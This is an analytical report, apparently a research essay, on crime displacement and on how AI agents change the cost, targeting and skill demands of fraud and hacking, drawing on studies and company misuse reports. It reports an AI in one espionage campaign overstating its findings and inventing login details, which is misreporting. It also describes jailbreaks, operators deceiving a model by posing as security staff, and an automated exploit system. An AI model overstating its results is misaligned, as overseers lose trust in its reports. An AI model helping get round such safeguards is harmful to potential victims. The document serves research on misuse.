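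The Center itself warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, in which case the reviews undercount displacement. Some criminologists have suggested that offenders moved online on an enormous scale, because burglary, car theft and assault have fallen in many rich countries since the 1980s or 1990s while online crime has risen.

Farrell and Birks (2018), in *Did cybercrime cause the crime drop?*, reject the claim that cybercrime caused the fall in crime, and their argument from timing is strong. Burglary in the United States has declined since the early 1980s, and property crime in England and Wales peaked in 1992–1993. In 1993, only about 2% of Americans and 0.5% of people in Britain had used the internet. Also, only burglaries with forced entry fell, which better doors and windows would explain but cybercrime would not. Teenage joyriders are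 unlikely to have become hackers, since the skills, tools and rewards are so different. Farrell and Birks do find it plausible that some offenders later switched to internet-assisted fraud.

*What about cyberspace (and cybercrime alongside it)?* (2019), a reply to Farrell and Birks, argues that they dismissed the internet too quickly. It suggests that criminal opportunities shifted from physical to virtual space, partly because many young people were spending more time at home. This could reduce street crime and increase online crime without any individual offender switching, so those two trends in recorded crime would not establish displacement.

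The pandemic offers a small test of whether offenders move elsewhere. After the first lockdowns, several kinds of property and violent crime fell and online crime rose. If the same offenders had moved online only because they had fewer opportunities offline, online crime should have fallen again once streets and shops reopened. In Northern Ireland, online crime stayed high even after offline crime returned to pre-pandemic levels (Buil-Gil, Zeng and Kemp, 2023, *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high*). This suggests that much of the lasting rise was additional crime rather than displaced crime, although some offenders may have stayed online because they preferred it while others took their place offline.

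### OxyContin and heroin

Drug misuse, where the harm falls mainly on users, provides evidence that displacement can completely cancel a benefit. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller containing the opioid oxycodone. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was much harder to misuse. Purdue did not change the price or notify the public, so the new version acted purely as an effort barrier.

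*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) used monthly data to find when the trends in deaths changed. Heroin deaths began climbing in September 2010, the month after the reformulated pills arrived, and the death rate roughly quadrupled over the next four years. Deaths from other opioids, which had been rising fast, levelled off. The study found no reduction in the combined total, because each death from other opioids that the new pills prevented was matched by a heroin death.

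The number of prevented deaths is an estimate that assumes opioid deaths would otherwise have kept rising along their earlier trend. But other evidence supports the claim that users switched. None of the seven other opioids that the authorities tracked showed a similar downturn at that time, so a general crackdown is an unlikely explanation. Heroin deaths also grew most in states where heroin deaths and oxycodone use had both been high before the change. Those were the states where switching would have been easiest and where the most people had reason to switch.

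In the gas case, by contrast, nearly nine in ten of the deaths were not replaced by suicides by other means. A suicidal crisis may pass before the person finds another method, whereas addiction returns every day, and in 2010 an existing market could supply a cheaper drug.

### Attacks for hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell such attacks from a few dollars a month. The service carries out the attack once the customer chooses a target, so booters removed the need for skill long before AI agents existed. Many customers are thought to be minors, and typical uses include knocking an opponent out of an online game.

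In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when police closed many of these sites at once. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five came back under new addresses, after a median of 19 hours. A second wave of seizures on 5 May 2023 affected 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned.

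The revived sites drew 80–90% less traffic than the originals had. Yet the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40% after the first wave of takedowns and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. The season may explain part of the first fall, since attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

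Attacks recovered even though the seized sites did not. According to Vu and colleagues, the two services responsible for over half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, but they did not take on the other services' customers. Small new booters made up the difference. The data cannot show whether the old customers had moved to these new sites (displacement) or new customers had arrived (replacement). Some customers could have switched easily, because about a quarter of the roughly 650,000 internet addresses that reached the seized sites visited more than one of them.

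An earlier measure, aimed at customers, worked for longer. Customers who lose interest in attacking anyone have no reason to find another supplier. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped.

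### What predicts switching

These cases suggest that offenders switch when they have a strong and lasting motive, a close substitute exists, and an organised market makes it easy to find. All three conditions held for OxyContin. Booter customers often had weaker motives, but the substitutes were nearly identical, and the number of attacks returned to its earlier level after about six weeks.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists similar predictors: the offender's motivation, familiarity with alternatives, and available opportunities. It expects addicts, career criminals and people who offend for money to switch more than casual or expressive offenders. Blattman and colleagues interpret their results in Bogotá the same way. They think property crime moves because its motive lasts, while crimes of passion may not happen at all. This fits the earlier finding that casual offenders respond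 most to changes in effort, since people who give up easily have little reason to look for an alternative.

A money motive alone isn't enough to make offenders switch to another crime. Cheque fraud fell greatly when Sweden introduced new identification procedures. Evaluators checked a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have taken up and found no sign that they had. Presumably no other crime they knew how to commit was as easy.

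An organised market can also respond to new barriers by recruiting insiders. CREST Research describes how, after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, bypassing checks or supplying information and access cards.

In the older studies, displacement was limited partly because switching methods takes work. A burglar who wants to become a fraudster has a lot to learn. An AI agent that can already carry out the new method removes much of that work, so blocking one method may displace more crime in future than it did in the studies that Guerette and Bowers reviewed. Farrell and Birks's argument that joyriders could not become hackers would also be weaker today than in the 1990s.

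### The moved share

So far the question has been where offenders go when a method becomes harder. When an AI agent makes a method easier, the question is where they have come from. Some of the offences committed with agents are new, and others replace offences that the same people would have committed in an older way. Let d, the moved share, be the fraction that are replacements. Then

$$\text{net increase} = \text{gross increase} \times (1 - d)$$

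Suppose investigators count 1,000 frauds run by agents in a year, up from none. If 600 of them replaced frauds that would have happened anyway, d is 0.6 and the net increase is 400.

The moved share, d, has to count offences rather than offenders. A fraudster who used to deceive five people a year by hand might give up that method and deceive 50 a year with an agent. He has moved completely, but only five of his 50 frauds replace earlier ones, so d is 0.1 and the other 45 are additional. AI could therefore have added many frauds even if police reported that everyone arrested for AI-enabled fraud was already a fraudster.

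In earlier cases, d ranged from close to 0 to 1, too widely to suggest a typical value. It was close to 0 for the Hyundai and Kia thefts, since thefts of other makes did not fall. Among measures that made something harder, the equivalent share was about a third for the immobiliser, judging by the early version of that study, and 1 for OxyContin. There appears to be no published estimate for any AI-enabled crime.

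The value could even be negative, because an easier method can encourage other offences as well as replace them. Failed attempts to steal Hyundais, for example, probably added to vandalism. This is diffusion in reverse, and it would make the net increase larger than the gross increase.

Moved offences can still be more harmful than the ones they replace, which Guerette calls malign displacement. If each of the 600 moved frauds in the example would have cost its victim $1,000 by the old method but costs $1,500 with an agent, victims lose an extra $300,000 even though the number of frauds is the same. The change can also be benign, as when a syndicate replaces trafficked typists with software and takes no more from its victims than before.

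### When an AI provider refuses

Displacement also applies to access to AI. A company that refuses a harmful request, or bans the person who made it, makes misuse take more effort. The user may give up, reword the request, open a new account, try another company or switch to an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone with suitable hardware run it.

Nobody seems to know how often each of these happens. No published study appears to follow refused or banned users from one provider to the next. Such a study would be difficult because the company that bans someone cannot tell where they go, the next company cannot tell why they came, and a person running a model on their own computer leaves no record with either. The findings on Grok and 4chan described earlier are consistent with users moving between platforms, but neither is based on tracking individual users.

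The booter takedowns, probably the closest comparison, suggest that misuse of one provider's service could fall by 80% or more while total misuse soon returned to its old level. A company's count of banned accounts is therefore poor evidence of harm prevented. The comparison is imperfect because police removed dozens of suppliers in a well-publicised operation, whereas a ban quietly removes one customer from a supplier that stays open.

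Many models can do simple tasks such as writing a plausible message to a stranger. Rival chatbots are easy to find, so a determined fraudster who wants such a message will probably switch within minutes, though someone who asked on impulse might not bother. For a long and difficult task that only the most capable agents can complete, there may be no close substitute, and running an open-weight model takes some skill and money.

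Even users who switch may achieve less. Suppose that 70% of refused users go elsewhere, and that the substitute lets them complete half as many offences. The refusal then prevents 65% of the harm, because 35% of the offences still occur. If the substitute were just as good as the original, the refusal would prevent only 30%. Any estimate of how much harm a refusal prevents therefore needs to account for both the share of users who switch and the quality of the substitute.

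Refusals might also reduce misuse elsewhere, an effect called diffusion of benefits. After the booter takedowns, Vu and colleagues found that users of a large hacking forum expressed more fear of arrest than five years earlier, and claimed far less often that the attacks were legal. A banned AI user might similarly suspect that other companies are watching, or that somebody has told the police. This is speculation, but researchers could test it.

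A company's refusal achieves nothing only if every user it turns away gets equally good help elsewhere. The OxyContin case shows that such complete displacement is possible, but most of the research on physical crime suggests it is unusual. Other companies' policies can also change. One company's refusal prevents more misuse when fewer rivals will do the task, and the last company to refuse can prevent a great deal. Open-weight models limit how much refusals can prevent, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A substitute will therefore remain available for any task those models do well, whatever the companies decide.

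## Labour and time: how cheap attempts change volume and targets

How much a provider's refusal prevents depends partly on what the agent does for the offender, and in much fraud and hacking it supplies labour. Most people a fraudster approaches never pay, so most of the work goes into failed attempts. Offenders who rely on human labour for these attempts have to be selective. An AI agent reduces the human time each failed attempt takes, which changes how many attempts an offender can make and which people are worth targeting.

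### The cost of failure

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated the choice of targets as a problem of arithmetic. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, called a person viable if an attack on them would make money. Suppose that a share d of N people is viable, that each success brings a net gain G, and that each failed approach costs C. Approaching everyone then earns

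$$R = N\,[\,dG - (1-d)\,C\,]$$

which is positive only if

$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

Suppose G is $2,000 and C is $20, mostly for the time someone spends talking to a target who then drops out. Approaching everyone pays only if more than about 1% of people are viable. If an agent cuts the cost of a failure to $0.20, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, or one person in 10,000.

In a population of one million with 1,000 viable targets, an offender who approached everyone at the higher cost, about $20 per person, would take $2 million from victims but spend about $20 million on failed attempts. At the lower cost, about 20 cents per person, failed attempts would cost about $200,000, and the same fraud would make a profit of about $1.8 million.

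In 2012, sending a message already cost almost nothing, and the expense came from handling the replies. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) called an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to its cost. Mass phishing and computer viruses qualified, but most kinds of attack did not, because they took some effort for each target. Even the advance-fee email stopped being scalable once somebody answered it, because a person then had to take over the correspondence. An agent that can conduct the correspondence makes that part scalable too.

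### Choosing whom to approach

Offenders usually have some idea of who is likely to pay, so they can decide person by person whom to approach. An approach is worth making if the chance that the person is viable exceeds the same threshold, C/(G+C). With the figures above, the offender leaves alone anyone whose chance of being viable is below 1% when a failure costs $20, or below 0.01% when it costs $0.20.

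How many more victims this produces depends on how well offenders can tell viable targets from non-viable ones. In Herley's main example, they rank a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. For an offender who maximises profit, applying that example to the same million people gives the following results.

| | Failure costs $20 | Failure costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| People approached | 15,000 | 643,000 |
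| Victims | 358 | 985 |
| Share of approaches that succeed | 2.4% | 0.15% |
| Profit | $421,000 | $1.84 million |

The number of people approached rises more than fortyfold, but the number of victims less than triples. The offender was already finding over a third of the viable targets by choosing carefully, and most of the extra approaches go to people who will never pay. Counting attempts would therefore greatly overstate the growth in losses, although unwanted approaches are also a nuisance and lead people to distrust honest strangers.

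The result is very different for frauds that work on very few people. If only one person in 100,000 is viable, an offender who pays $20 for each failure reaches about 0.2% of viable victims, because searching for the rest would cost more than it earned. At $0.20 per failure, the share is 36%. In a country of 200 million people, the number of victims rises from about four to more than 700. The same hundredfold cut in cost gives an elasticity of about −0.2 in the first example and −1.1 in this one, which is a good reason not to apply an elasticity from one crime to another.

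These calculations overestimate offenders, who seldom know how many people are viable targets or how good their own judgement is. According to Herley, they can find out only by trial and error, which is hard on a small budget. If one approach in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, an offender who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At $0.20 each, $10,000 buys 50,000 approaches and about 50 successes. Some marginal offenders may have stayed out of fraud because they could not afford a long run of failures. Cheap attempts would remove that obstacle, whether or not an agent makes up for their lack of skill.

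### People who were not worth approaching

Low costs matter most to people whom offenders used to ignore, such as those without much money. If one approach in 1,000 succeeds and each failure costs $20, an offender must take about $20,000 from each victim to break even. If each failure costs $0.20, the offender needs only about $200, an amount that far more people have and that many victims would not bother to report losing.

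Romance-baiting syndicates already reserve weeks of trust-building for the people likely to yield the most money. Gressel and colleagues found that workers question new contacts about their job, family and investments, and drop those who have limited means, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Once an agent does the talking, the syndicates have much less reason to drop anyone. Lonely people with small savings, and wary people who might be persuaded after another two months, would be worth pursuing.

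Language also protected some people, because a syndicate needed workers who could write in their language. By 2025, chatbots that translate had already weakened that protection.

Agents may also expose sceptical people to more convincing scams. Of the scam emails Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although the country was already widely associated with fraud. Herley argues that an absurd story saves labour because people who see through it never reply, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible. A more believable email would draw in more people who eventually pay, but also so many who back out late that the scammer would lose money. If an agent can answer every reply for a few cents, the scammer no longer needs to put sceptics off and might as well send everyone a plausible story. This is an inference from Herley's model, and nobody appears to have tested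 it on real scam emails.

### How good an agent's attention is

Conversations that take little human effort are of little use to an offender if they deceive nobody. The best evidence on this is still the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which volunteers chatted with both an agent and a human partner. Ten of the 32 people who began it withdrew for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study, and the reported results cover the remaining 22. The agent made small typing errors, paused before answering and went offline at night.

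The volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the agent and trusted it more (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and a sense of connection, and was not statistically significant on two other scales, including one for reliability. Several volunteers suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them accepted an excuse and carried on. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 could say which.

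The agent's lead in getting volunteers to install an app (46% against 18%) is less reliable. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have preferred one of them. Chance may also explain part of the gap. In a standard test for paired answers, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is between 3% and 18%, depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests.

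An agent does not have to be more persuasive than a person to increase the volume of fraud, though. If agents succeeded with only half as many people, 0.05% of the population would be viable instead of 0.1%, which is still five times the threshold at $0.20 per failure. A more serious gap in the evidence is that the researchers asked the volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Real targets can ignore a stranger's first message, and most presumably do, so the experiment provides little evidence of how many an agent could draw into a conversation.

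By 2025, some syndicates were running small trials in which one worker used AI to write to several victims at once. The number of conversations was still limited by what a worker could manage, but each worker could manage more.

Spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a deceptive message for one recipient, also used to require work on each target. Herley classed it as non-scalable for that reason, but accepted that well-researched messages may succeed far more often than generic ones. If the research costs $20 and a success is worth $2,000, the attacker has to fool about one recipient in 100 to break even. An AI model that compiles the same background from public posts for a few cents would let the attacker profit from targeting even people who almost never fall for such messages.

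Success rates are difficult to measure ethically, because somebody has to try to deceive the person the message describes. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured suspicion instead. One group of people rated three AI-written emails and another group rated three real spear-phishing emails; each set also included two harmless emails. These ratings can show whether AI-written messages look less suspicious than criminals' own, but they can't provide the success rate that the threshold depends on, because people reading an email in a survey are not deciding whether to click on it at work.

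### Espionage with a handful of human decisions

Intruders face the same costs as fraudsters, except that their labour is more expensive. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 gives some idea of how much of that labour an agent can replace. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, and that after choosing the targets, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, such as whether to move from examining a network to breaking into it, or which data to take.

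The company's report gives times for two examples. In one, the AI took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, the AI took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The AI therefore worked for roughly 20 to 30 minutes per minute of human attention, and it worked on several targets at once.

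The overall saving was smaller than those examples suggest. Anthropic estimated that humans supplied 10–20% of the total effort, so the same staff could have run at most five to ten times as many operations as before. The AI often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, such as login details that did not work or "secret" information that was already public. The operators had to use some of the time they saved to verify every result, which takes skill.

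All these figures come from one company, which sells the AI involved and recommends AI for defence against such attacks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that security critics were sceptical. The company first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is much lower, but still faster than any person could work.

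The group used its spare labour against only roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A state that wants particular secrets has no use for 600,000 random targets, so this kind of offender uses spare labour to make more simultaneous attempts on a short list.

### An attack system with no human decisions

A year later, an automated system was attacking targets that few skilled hackers would have spent weeks on. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report by Google's threat intelligence group, describes a system named exploit_agent that investigators found on an exposed server. It watched for security updates to popular web software, used several AI models to infer which flaw each update had fixed, and then attacked sites that had not yet installed the update. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*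 (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack to run from beginning to end without a person involved. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) notes that the previous edition of the report, two months earlier, had found no such system in use against real targets.

The server also held data stolen from victims, so the system had worked at least sometimes. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Each is probably a much less valuable target than a bank or a ministry, so the attacks would make sense only if each attempt took very little labour and time.

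This case also involves time, which limits attacks differently from labour. A security update reveals a flaw, and the number of exposed computers shrinks as people install it. Suppose half of the remaining exposed computers get the update each week. An attacker who needs three weeks to prepare finds an eighth of the original computers still exposed, while one who needs a day finds about 90%. The faster attacker has about seven times as many targets without doing any more work on each.

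Other attacks in 2026 were similarly fast. Riley describes a campaign, apparently built with AI, that hit hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in a print-management program became public. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports an earlier case in which one financially motivated attacker planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Google's chief threat analyst told Matthews that most attackers were still exploiting known, unfixed flaws rather than using groundbreaking methods, but were doing so much faster and at a much larger scale.

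Working at this speed made exploit_agent less stealthy. A careful intruder limits activity that might attract attention, but exploit_agent left what Otto calls noisy forensic traces. Riley adds that, for now, such traces make these systems easier to detect. In the terms of situational crime prevention, the operator reduced the effort but increased the risk of detection.

The effect of these systems on the total number of attacks is less clear. Otto reports Google's count of newly exploited flaws that the software's makers had not known about. The count averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026 before reaching 22 in August. The rise is consistent with AI having made flaws easier to find, but the count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, and August may be exceptional.

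### What limits volume

If attempts cost almost nothing, why don't offenders attack everyone all the time? Herley similarly asked why there was so little spam. Part of the answer is that offenders run out of victims. In the earlier example with 1,000 viable people, the offender reaches 985 of them once a failure costs $0.20, so cutting the cost by another factor of 100 could add at most 15.

Competition also reduces the number of victims available to each offender, since others seldom take long to adopt a profitable method. The attacks of 2026 show signs of this crowding. On the exploit_agent server, investigators found a script that removed other attackers' means of access from computers those attackers had already broken into.

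Total earnings can be small even when attempts are nearly free. Spam reached most people online, but Herley cites an estimate that the owners of a network responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned $2.7 million from it, and another that put the revenue of all spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year. Spam is only a partial guide to AI agents because it mostly advertised cheap goods in a single impersonal message, whereas romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

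The quality of attempts also tends to fall as their number rises. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed methods for exploiting them appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Worthless attempts take up some of defenders' time, but they also waste the time of any offender who relies on them.

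Defenders adapt as well, and an attack on millions of people gives them plenty of warning. Email filters could recognise mass phishing because the messages resembled one another. This defence may be weaker against agents, which can write a different message to each person.

Decoys are a much weaker defence when attempts are cheap. Herley proposed planting these false targets, which look plausible and waste the offender's effort. Suppose that decoys outnumber the million real people by nine to one, and that offenders cannot tell them from ordinary people who would never pay. When a failure costs $20, decoys reduce the number of victims under the most profitable strategy from 358 to about 52, preventing six in seven frauds. When a failure costs $0.20, the number falls only from 985 to 818, or by about one in six. Defenders could use their own agents to run far more decoys, but these would no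 longer waste the offender's time.

Detection limits the number of attempts regardless of the price of labour. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds and one in 1,000 leads somebody to shut the operation down. The offender can then expect about ten successes before the operation ends, whether an attempt costs $20 or $0.20. The espionage campaign partly followed this pattern. Its operators had deceived the AI by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them, and Anthropic closed their accounts.

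Detection matters more when starting again is expensive. The booter websites that returned after the FBI's seizures were typically back within a day. In romance-baiting, syndicates often paid $70–100 for the identity behind each social media or dating profile, according to Gressel and colleagues. If a platform closes such a profile after 100 approaches, the identity adds $0.70–1 to the cost of each approach, several times the $0.20 assumed for the agent's work. The share of people who must be viable targets for approaching everyone to be profitable then rises from 0.01% to about 0.05%. If the platform closes the profile only after 1,000 approaches, the identity adds at most $0.10 to each, and the required share changes little.

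## Skill: whether execution by an agent replaces know-how

Reducing the effort each attempt takes is of little use to someone who lacks the skill to succeed. Most of the offenders in the previous section already knew how to deceive people or break into networks, and agents mainly saved them work. If an agent also supplied the know-how, it could enable people who could not have committed the offence before, however many hours they put in.

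### Why execution demands less than advice

A novice who relies on advice has to understand it, apply it to a situation that never quite matches the description, and work out what went wrong when it fails. Fixing errors is often the hardest part, and it matters more the longer the task is. Suppose an offence has n steps, the offender makes a mistake on a share e of them, and they notice and repair a share r of their mistakes. If a single unrepaired mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of finishing is

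$$P = [1 - e(1-r)]^n$$

If a task has 20 steps and people make a mistake on one step in ten, a novice who cannot repair any mistakes finishes 12% of attempts. Someone who repairs half of their mistakes finishes 36%, and someone who repairs nine in ten finishes 82%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and some mistakes do no harm. But they suggest why good instructions are often not enough. The writer cannot foresee every error, and a reader who only half understands the instructions cannot improvise.

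An agent can run a command, read the error message and try something else, so it can fix mistakes without the user knowing about them. The user needs only a goal and enough judgement to tell whether the result is good.

Ready-made scripts, like booters, already let criminals commit offences without learning to program. But a script follows a fixed procedure and tends to fail when the target differs from what its author expected. Agents will therefore probably help most with offences in which every target is different, and little with those that a ready-made script already handles.

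### What the user still has to know

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning them into money, even in highly automated hacking. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

How much skill it takes to notice failure depends on the offence. A fraudster can see whether the money has arrived. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group in Yemen test-fired a rocket after using Claude to write guidance software. They could see without help that the test had failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. It is harder for a hacker to tell whether a file of supposed secrets returned by an agent is real, as the operators of the November 2025 espionage campaign learned when their AI made things up.

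Setting up an agent also takes skill. The user has to connect it to suitable tools, divide the work and keep a record of progress between sessions. But a few skilled people can do most of this for everyone else. Anthropic found that several of the hacking operations used publicly available agent software or modified versions of it.

Getting around safeguards also takes skill, because the user has to find a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. On underground forums, jailbreaks for the main commercial models became hard to find after late 2024, and most stopped working within a week or so. Experienced users can keep looking for new ones, but a novice may give up.

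### What forum users report

That observation about jailbreaks comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, the largest study of how ordinary cybercriminals have taken up AI. They searched an archive of underground forums for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others.

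They found plenty of excitement but little sign that AI had lowered the skill barrier. People who could already program said that chatbots saved them time. Novices got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts. Several users explained that without some grasp of programming, you cannot tell which part of the code has broken or even ask the chatbot to fix it. When one user posted an AI-assisted method for hiding malicious software, another joked that a security analyst could deal with it in an hour and go home.

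Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill was never much of a barrier to this kind of crime, because most offenders already used other people's code or paid for a service. The difficult parts were administration, dealing with customers, avoiding detection and getting the money out. An AI that wrote code therefore gave offenders little uplift over what they could already do.

Newcomers also valued the friendships and identity that came from learning to hack with other people, which a chatbot tutor could not give them. Chatbots advertised for crime attracted long, enthusiastic threads, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that novices had learned from these chatbots or used them to build working tools.

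The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. From January 2026, large numbers of forum users began using Claude for programming. The newcomers among them complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished software with AI and then complained that they could not make money from it, so their main obstacle was now running a business rather than writing the program.

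Open forums give a partial view because they leave out invitation-only groups and larger criminal organisations, and a novice who had succeeded with an agent might not post about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the gains were real, somebody would be selling guides and tools, and they found almost none for sale. This is a good argument about older criminal tools but a weaker one about agents, because anyone can get an agent from a mainstream company. When forum users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use those companies' agents.

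The conclusion also depends on the researchers' reading of the threads rather than on a count. They had a language model sort the threads, and it labelled only 106 as accounts of someone overcoming a barrier, but they found that its specific labels were nearly always wrong and did not rely on them.

### What banned accounts show

Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

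Guru and colleagues designed the scale so that a dangerous attempt would score highly even if nobody could identify a victim, so a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded. They also accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. Because the figures are shares, they would also rise if Anthropic had become better at stopping minor offenders early.

The correlation between a person's technical skill and the rest of their risk score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the least skilled people used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company concludes that AI can now do the work inside a compromised network for people who could not have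 done it themselves.

The way Anthropic selected the accounts could produce the same pattern, because the study includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse. A novice who tried for an evening and failed would leave little detail, so the novices in the study are probably the ones who got furthest. Skill could hardly matter among those 832 accounts even if it matters a great deal among everyone who tries. Also, an account that used a technique did not necessarily succeed with it.

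Most accounts still used AI to prepare for attacks rather than to carry them out. About 67% used it to write malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues report that more people of low and moderate skill were using models in live operations in the second half of the year. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the forum study.

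### Labour and skill in Anthropic's September report

By September, Anthropic was making the stronger claim that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It also wrote that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its hacking cases support the claim about labour much better than the claim about sophistication.

A French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. They also built a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name, and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data. A year or two earlier, this would probably have taken a team. But the activist also designed custom tools and exploited a previously undocumented flaw, and it is unclear how much of that they could have done without AI.

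Another operation, which targeted about 50 organisations, included two computing undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had been an intern at a security company. They were junior compared with the staff of a professional intelligence service, but they were not novices.

Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, terms it introduces when discussing hacking. Its other cases can be sorted the same way, and they show very different kinds of gain.

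The largest gains were in scale. A Chinese company used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people on more than 20 dating apps it ran. In two weeks, these personas exchanged some 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users, or up to 94 per user. The company still recruited real people, about one for every three invented ones, because Claude could not make a live video call.

Greater output did not always bring greater influence. A French advertising agency used Claude in place of writers and translators to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in roughly 20 languages, but hardly any real people seem to have responded. Of the influence operations in the report, those with the widest genuine reach used state broadcasters, which already had the audiences that the AI could not supply.

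Paperwork sped up the most. One user had Claude draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The application was for a laboratory that already had the facilities for the work.

Depth is closest to skill, and the results for it are mixed. In the clearest example of an agent replacing a skill, a Chinese-speaking operator with no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria. Over several days, Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they came in and checked whether the approach was convincing. The operator could not have held those conversations alone, although an interpreter could have helped. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a state surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. By contrast, the people who used Claude to write weapons software already had the hardware and knew how it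 worked. In one biology case, Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.

In these cases, agents replaced skills for producing text or code, such as translation and programming. They helped much less when people needed an audience, a face on a video call or experience with physical equipment.

### Whether the sources conflict

The three main sources differ in almost every way that could affect their conclusions.

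| | Hughes and colleagues | Guru and colleagues | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | Users of open cybercrime forums | Holders of banned Claude accounts | State groups, criminals, companies and activists |
| Period | November 2022 to July 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Selection | Keyword search, then several samples | Accounts with enough detail to analyse | The most notable and novel cases |
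| Measure | What people said about AI | Techniques used, and a risk score | What each operation did with Claude |
| Interest | Academics sceptical of AI hype | Staff of the company that sells Claude | The company that sells Claude |

Anthropic benefits if people believe that its models are powerful and that it catches those who misuse them. But its September report describes several failures of its safeguards, which a company interested only in publicity would probably have left out. Hughes and colleagues have no product to sell, but they call their paper critical, and Collier had already argued that cybercrime depends little on technical skill. Their finding that safeguards hold novices back is more credible because, as they remark, it is not what one would expect from critics of the industry.

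Most of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different people. The forum study describes typical amateurs, while Anthropic describes people who stood out. If one forum user in 200 learned to run an agent well, the forums would look much the same as before, but 100,000 users would include 500 newly capable offenders, enough to give a company's investigators a heavy caseload.

Forum novices were still complaining in July 2026, although AI had probably become much better at hacking since December 2025, when the earlier of the two forum samples ended. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would have become nearly three times as long by July, when the later sample ended. The institute's *How fast is autonomous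 AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models released after the estimate had beaten that trend. The models' ability was therefore probably not what held the novices back. They may have lacked a way past the safeguards, access to the strongest models or a workable plan for making money.

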